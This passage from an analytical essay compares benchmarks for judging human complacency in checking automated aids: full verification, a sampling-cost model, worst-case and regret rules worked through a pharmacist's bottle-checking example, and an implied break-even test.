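In training this time, the aid correctly diagnosed every fault it detected, but for half the participants its alarm missed two faults out of ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, missed two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one. Participants looked at 60% of the relevant readings on average, whichever training they had received, and 74% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had looked at 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

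The score therefore distinguished fairly well between people who would catch a wrong diagnosis and people who would not. But even those who caught it had scored below 100% on average, so by this standard they were somewhat complacent too. About a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had seen all the readings they needed to reject it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) likewise found that people follow wrong advice partly because they check too little and partly because they discount what they have checked.

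Bahner and colleagues call their list of readings a "normative model" and cite Moray for the idea. But Moray's benchmark was the best way to divide attention across the whole job, while full verification ignores every task except checking. The students also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared about once a minute, so every click spent checking took time from other tasks. For the pharmacist, full verification means opening every bottle. If her machine miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, she would spend $20,000, on average, to prevent one loss of $2,000. Full verification is the maximum amount of checking rather than the best amount, so nobody can exceed it and count as sceptical.

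It also ignores what operators have seen. Suppose one person has received ten correct diagnoses and another has received eight correct and two wrong. Under the uniform prior, the first should expect 8% of diagnoses to be wrong and the second 25%. If verifying takes effort, the second has a much better reason to do it. When wrong diagnoses in training lead people to verify more, they may be overcoming complacency or responding to evidence that the aid is less reliable, and the verification score would rise in either case.

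Full verification is easier to defend when the burden of a check is tiny compared with any plausible expected loss, or when someone in authority has ordered it. For example, a pharmacy could require its staff to count every bottle of a dangerous drug. A pharmacist who skipped one would break that rule however good the machine was, but this wouldn't show that she had misjudged how often to check.

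The standard also needs a complete list of things to look at. A diagnosis has such a list, but an operator watching for faults that the alarm might miss could always look more often, so Bahner and colleagues could only compare their two groups on this part of the job. Between faults, people who had experienced missed alarms in training made 19 clicks a minute to see readings, and the others made 14. The first time the alarm failed in the test, 18% of the experienced group overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. The second time, 22% of the others overlooked it. One missed alarm was apparently enough to change how they worked, but the figures can't be used to determine whether 14 clicks a minute was too few.

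### Counting the share of failures missed

Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model takes the other tasks into account, but its recommended rate of checking is the same however reliable the automation is, because of how the model measures cost.

In the model, a person can look at only one of the three displays (engines, steering and fuel) at a time and can take at most one look a second. The penalty for neglecting the engine display is the share of automation failures that the person misses. For steering, it is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside its target area, and for fuel, the share of time that the level is outside its limits. Each penalty runs from 1, if the person never looks at the display, to 0, if she looks at nothing else. The best strategy has the lowest total penalty.

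Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find out how quickly each cost falls as operators look more often. Operators looked at one display at a time, paced by a metronome. Bagheri and Jamieson fitted a curve to each set of results and calculated the best division of looks. The engine display should get 23.2% of looks when the automation corrects 87.5% of malfunctions, and 22.8% when it corrects 56.25%. In both cases, operators should look at the engine display about every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

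The engines malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The better automation left two of these failures for the participant to catch, and the worse automation left seven. Each failure stayed on the display for ten seconds, so her chance of catching it depended on how often she looked, not on how many other failures there were. At any given rate of looking, she would therefore miss about the same share of failures with either kind of automation. The model also sets the penalty for missing every failure at 1, whether there are two or seven, so the best rate of looking was almost the same for both.

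The same step would remove the failure rate from the interval model, in which the total cost per hour is c/T + λDT/2. If the researcher replaces λD, which grows with the number of failures, with a fixed weight w, the best interval becomes

T = √(2c/w),

and λ has gone.

Bagheri and Jamieson measured losses this way because the experimenters had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. Missing every failure therefore had to be as bad as keeping the aircraft outside its area for the whole session. That is reasonable for scoring a laboratory task, but in a pharmacy it would mean that a machine with two miscounts a year deserved as much checking as one with 700. If losses add up, missing seven failures is 3.5 times as bad as missing two, and the engine display should count for 3.5 times as much in the total. In this simulation, the correction might not have changed the recommendation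 much, because Bagheri and Jamieson found that people could do almost perfectly on all three tasks at once.

They recognized part of the problem when they suggested that finding failures rewards people for looking, which could partly explain why participants with reliable automation looked at the engine display less. At the same rate of looking, a participant with the more reliable automation finds two failures in ten minutes instead of seven, so more of her looks find nothing. The model counts such a look only as a missed chance to look elsewhere.

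Their reanalysis used eye movements from 24 people, whom they had tracked for twelve ten-minute blocks in a repeat of the 1993 experiment. People in every condition looked at the steering display less than the model recommended and at the fuel display more. The group with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher cost because of how it monitored the engine display. That group's monitoring got worse over the first three blocks, as complacency would predict, but then improved, and by the eighth block it was similar to that of the other groups.

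Bagheri and Jamieson conclude from this improvement that complacency was not the cause, but the improvement is weak evidence. Across all conditions, the change in overall cost from block to block was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). A person who was complacent for half an hour and then decided to be more careful would also produce this pattern. And although these participants came to look at the engine display about as efficiently as the others, they still detected fewer failures.

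The model's optimum is also too demanding to use as a pass mark. It assumes that people never look away from the displays, but participants had to look down at the keyboard to control the fuel pumps. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore use it to compare strategies, not as a goal. In their results, the group with constantly unreliable automation also differed significantly from the optimum, though nobody had suspected that group of complacency.

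### Planning for the worst case

Suppose a researcher knows only that the pharmacist's machine miscounts between 1 bottle in 10,000 and 1 in 100. One cautious rule, minimax, is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. Opening a bottle costs $2 at any failure rate, while leaving it shut costs $20 on average at the worst rate, 1 in 100. Under this rule, the pharmacist should open every bottle, as she should for any range whose upper end is above her break-even rate of 1 in 1,000.

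If the researcher does not rule out any failure rate, the worst case is a machine that miscounts every bottle, and each unopened bottle costs the full $2,000. Guarding against every possible rate therefore means checking every bottle whenever a failure costs more than a check. Experience with the machine makes almost no difference, because even a machine that miscounts most bottles could, in principle, fill 600 in a row correctly.

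A milder rule uses regret, meaning the difference between what the pharmacist pays and what she would have paid if she had known the failure rate. Suppose she opens a fraction q of the bottles, picked at random. If the machine miscounts 1 in 10,000, she should have opened none. Each bottle she opens costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of 20 cents, so her average regret is 1.80q dollars a bottle. If the machine miscounts 1 in 100, she should have opened them all. Each bottle she leaves shut loses $20 when checking would have cost $2, so her regret is 18(1 − q) dollars. Opening more bottles raises the first figure and lowers the second, and the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

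1.80q = 18(1 − q), so q = 18/19.8, or about 0.91.

She should open 91% of the bottles. Her regret is then at most $1.64 a bottle, since failure rates between the two ends of the range give less regret. Opening every bottle, as minimax requires, would risk a regret of $1.80 a bottle, so on this range the regret rule requires only slightly less checking than minimax.

For any range that includes the break-even rate, the fraction to open is

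q = (p_high − c/L)/(p_high − p_low),

where p_high and p_low are the ends of the range. The lower end hardly matters here. If the researcher set it at zero, the answer would be 90%. The upper end matters a great deal. If the researcher believed that no machine of this type could miscount more than 1 bottle in 500, the pharmacist should open 53%, and if the limit were 1 in 10, she should open 99%. A researcher who avoids choosing a prior must therefore defend a maximum failure rate instead, and an operator she calls complacent could fairly ask where it came from.

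Using the rule is also close to assuming a prior. Opening some bottles at random and leaving the others shut is one of the best policies only for someone whose mean failure rate is exactly at break-even. If the only possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, she must put the chance of the worse rate at 9.1%. At 10%, as in an earlier example, she should open every bottle.

Her own record could supply the upper end of the range. By the rule of three, after n correct bottles and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the lower end stays at 1 in 10,000, she should open 82% of bottles after 600 correct ones, 53% after 1,500 and none after 3,000. The pharmacist who stopped at 600 would therefore be complacent. But this judgment depends on the choice of 95% confidence. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n, and she could not stop until about 4,600 correct bottles.

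The recommendation also depends on whether the researcher measures regret as a difference or as a ratio. If the aim is to keep the worst-case ratio of the pharmacist's cost to the minimum cost as low as possible, she should open only half the bottles. At 1 miscount in 10,000, she would then pay $1.10 a bottle when the minimum was 20 cents. At 1 in 100, she would pay $11 when the minimum was $2. Both costs are 5.5 times the minimum, but the first exceeds it by 90 cents and the second by $9. If the pharmacy cares about money, the difference is the better measure, and opening 91% of the bottles is the better choice.

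Worst-case planning is much cheaper when failures last until someone finds them. In Rodrigues Dias's system, a check costs $1 and an undetected failure costs $20 an hour. If the system might fail anywhere from once in 100 hours to once in 10,000, an operator can plan for the geometric mean of the two rates (the square root of their product), which is once in 1,000 hours, and check every 10 hours. The true rate is then at most ten times higher or lower than the one she planned for, so, as in the earlier table, she pays at most 1.74 times the minimum. Any other interval would be best for a rate more than ten times away from one end of the range, so its maximum would be higher.

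Checking every 10 hours costs 47 cents an hour more than necessary at the bad end of the range, but only 5 cents more at the good end. An operator minimizing the largest regret in dollars would check about every 5.7 hours and waste at most 12 cents an hour.

The best checking intervals for the two ends of the failure-rate range are 3.2 and 32 hours. An operator who waits longer than 32 hours between checks is complacent at every rate in the range, and one who checks more often than every 3.2 hours is sceptical at every rate. Between these limits, the judgement depends on the actual failure rate, which nobody knows.

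### Working backwards from the operator's behaviour

A researcher can also turn the calculation round. An operator's checking interval T is optimal for one particular failure rate, which the interval formula gives as

λ = 2c/(DT²).

In Rodrigues Dias's system, checking every 100 hours would be best if the system failed once in 100,000 hours. When an operator checks at that interval, a researcher can ask whether the evidence available to the operator supported such a low failure rate, without knowing how often the system really fails.

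Under the case-by-case rule, a pharmacist who stops opening bottles is acting as if her machine's failure rate were below break-even, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose she had opened 4,000 bottles before she stopped. A machine exactly at break-even would have miscounted four of them, on average. The verdict depends on how many miscounts she had found:

- If she had found none, she was justified. A machine at break-even would produce so clean a record only 1.8% of the time, and a worse machine even less often.
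- If she had found nine or more, she was complacent. A machine at break-even would produce that many only 2.1% of the time, so she had good evidence that hers was worse.
- If she had found between one and eight, the verdict is undetermined. Her record was compatible with rates on both sides of break-even.

The limits come from the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who used 10% would still call the pharmacist justified after one miscount and complacent after eight. Researchers choose a threshold just as they choose a prior, but the threshold is openly a convention, and they can apply the same one to every operator and machine.

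This test leaves many cases undecided. A verdict of complacency after 4,000 bottles requires at least nine miscounts. If the machine really miscounts 1 bottle in 500, twice the break-even rate, there is only a 41% chance of seeing that many. After 600 correct bottles the verdict is undetermined, as it was when the researcher compared the uniform prior with Jeffreys' prior. No record of 600 bottles could have justified stopping, because the rule of three requires 3,000 correct bottles. That number grows with the loss from a miscount, so when failures are rare and serious, an operator's own checks can hardly ever support a verdict of "justified".

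Records from other people can settle such cases. In the notice described earlier, 400 pharmacies found 20 miscounts in 4,000 bottles of sticky tablets and four in 196,000 bottles of other tablets. Machines at the break-even failure rate would have made about four miscounts in the sticky tablets and 196 in the others. A pharmacist who had read the notice and still opened no bottles would be complacent about the sticky tablets but justified in not opening the others. If she had never seen the notice, the researcher would have to set it aside and judge her by her own record.

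The test still requires the costs, and people may disagree about them more than about the failure rate. The researcher can then calculate what loss would have made the operator's behaviour reasonable. After 600 correct bottles, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 200, so stopping was justified only if a miscount costs less than $400. Suppose the pharmacist believes that a short bottle merely annoys the customer and costs the shop $100. Her break-even rate is then 1 in 50, and 150 correct bottles are enough. Investigators cannot tell from her behaviour whether she thought miscounts were rare or harmless, the distinction Innes-Jones wanted them to draw, so they would have to ask her.

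The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows how far the test can differ from full verification. Before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, each participant had seen 19 or 21 correct ones, depending on the training group, and no wrong ones. That record puts an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of wrong diagnoses. Skipping full verification was therefore justified if the burden of verifying was more than 14% of the harm that a wrong repair would do. If a wrong repair only wasted the 60 seconds that a repair takes, verification was not worthwhile once it took longer than about eight seconds. If a wrong repair endangered the crew of the imaginary spacecraft, the test cannot determine whether skipping was justified. The average participant's verification score was 40% short of full verification, but the test could not class anyone as complacent, however harmful a wrong repair would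 be, because nobody had yet seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis.

An undetermined verdict means that the operator did not know whether checking was worthwhile. It does not clear her of fault, because if she had many more cases to handle, not knowing was a reason to keep checking. A stricter researcher could require operators to keep checking until their record justifies stopping. For the most serious failures, that would mean checking everything, as minimax also requires.

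The table compares the four kinds of benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the researcher needs | Possible verdicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full verification | A complete list of what an operator must look at to verify each case | Complacent or fully verified, but never sceptical | Ignores the cost of checking |
| Share of failures missed | Measurements of how each task suffers when the operator looks less often, and the importance of each task | Complacent, eutactic or sceptical | Treats missing all of two failures as no better than missing all of seven |
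| Worst-case rules | The costs, and the range of possible failure rates | Complacent, eutactic or sceptical (never sceptical if the rule requires checking everything) | The highest rate in the range largely decides the answer |
| Implied break-even rate | The costs, and the evidence the operator had when she cut back her checks | Complacent, justified or undetermined | Usually undetermined when failures are rare and serious |
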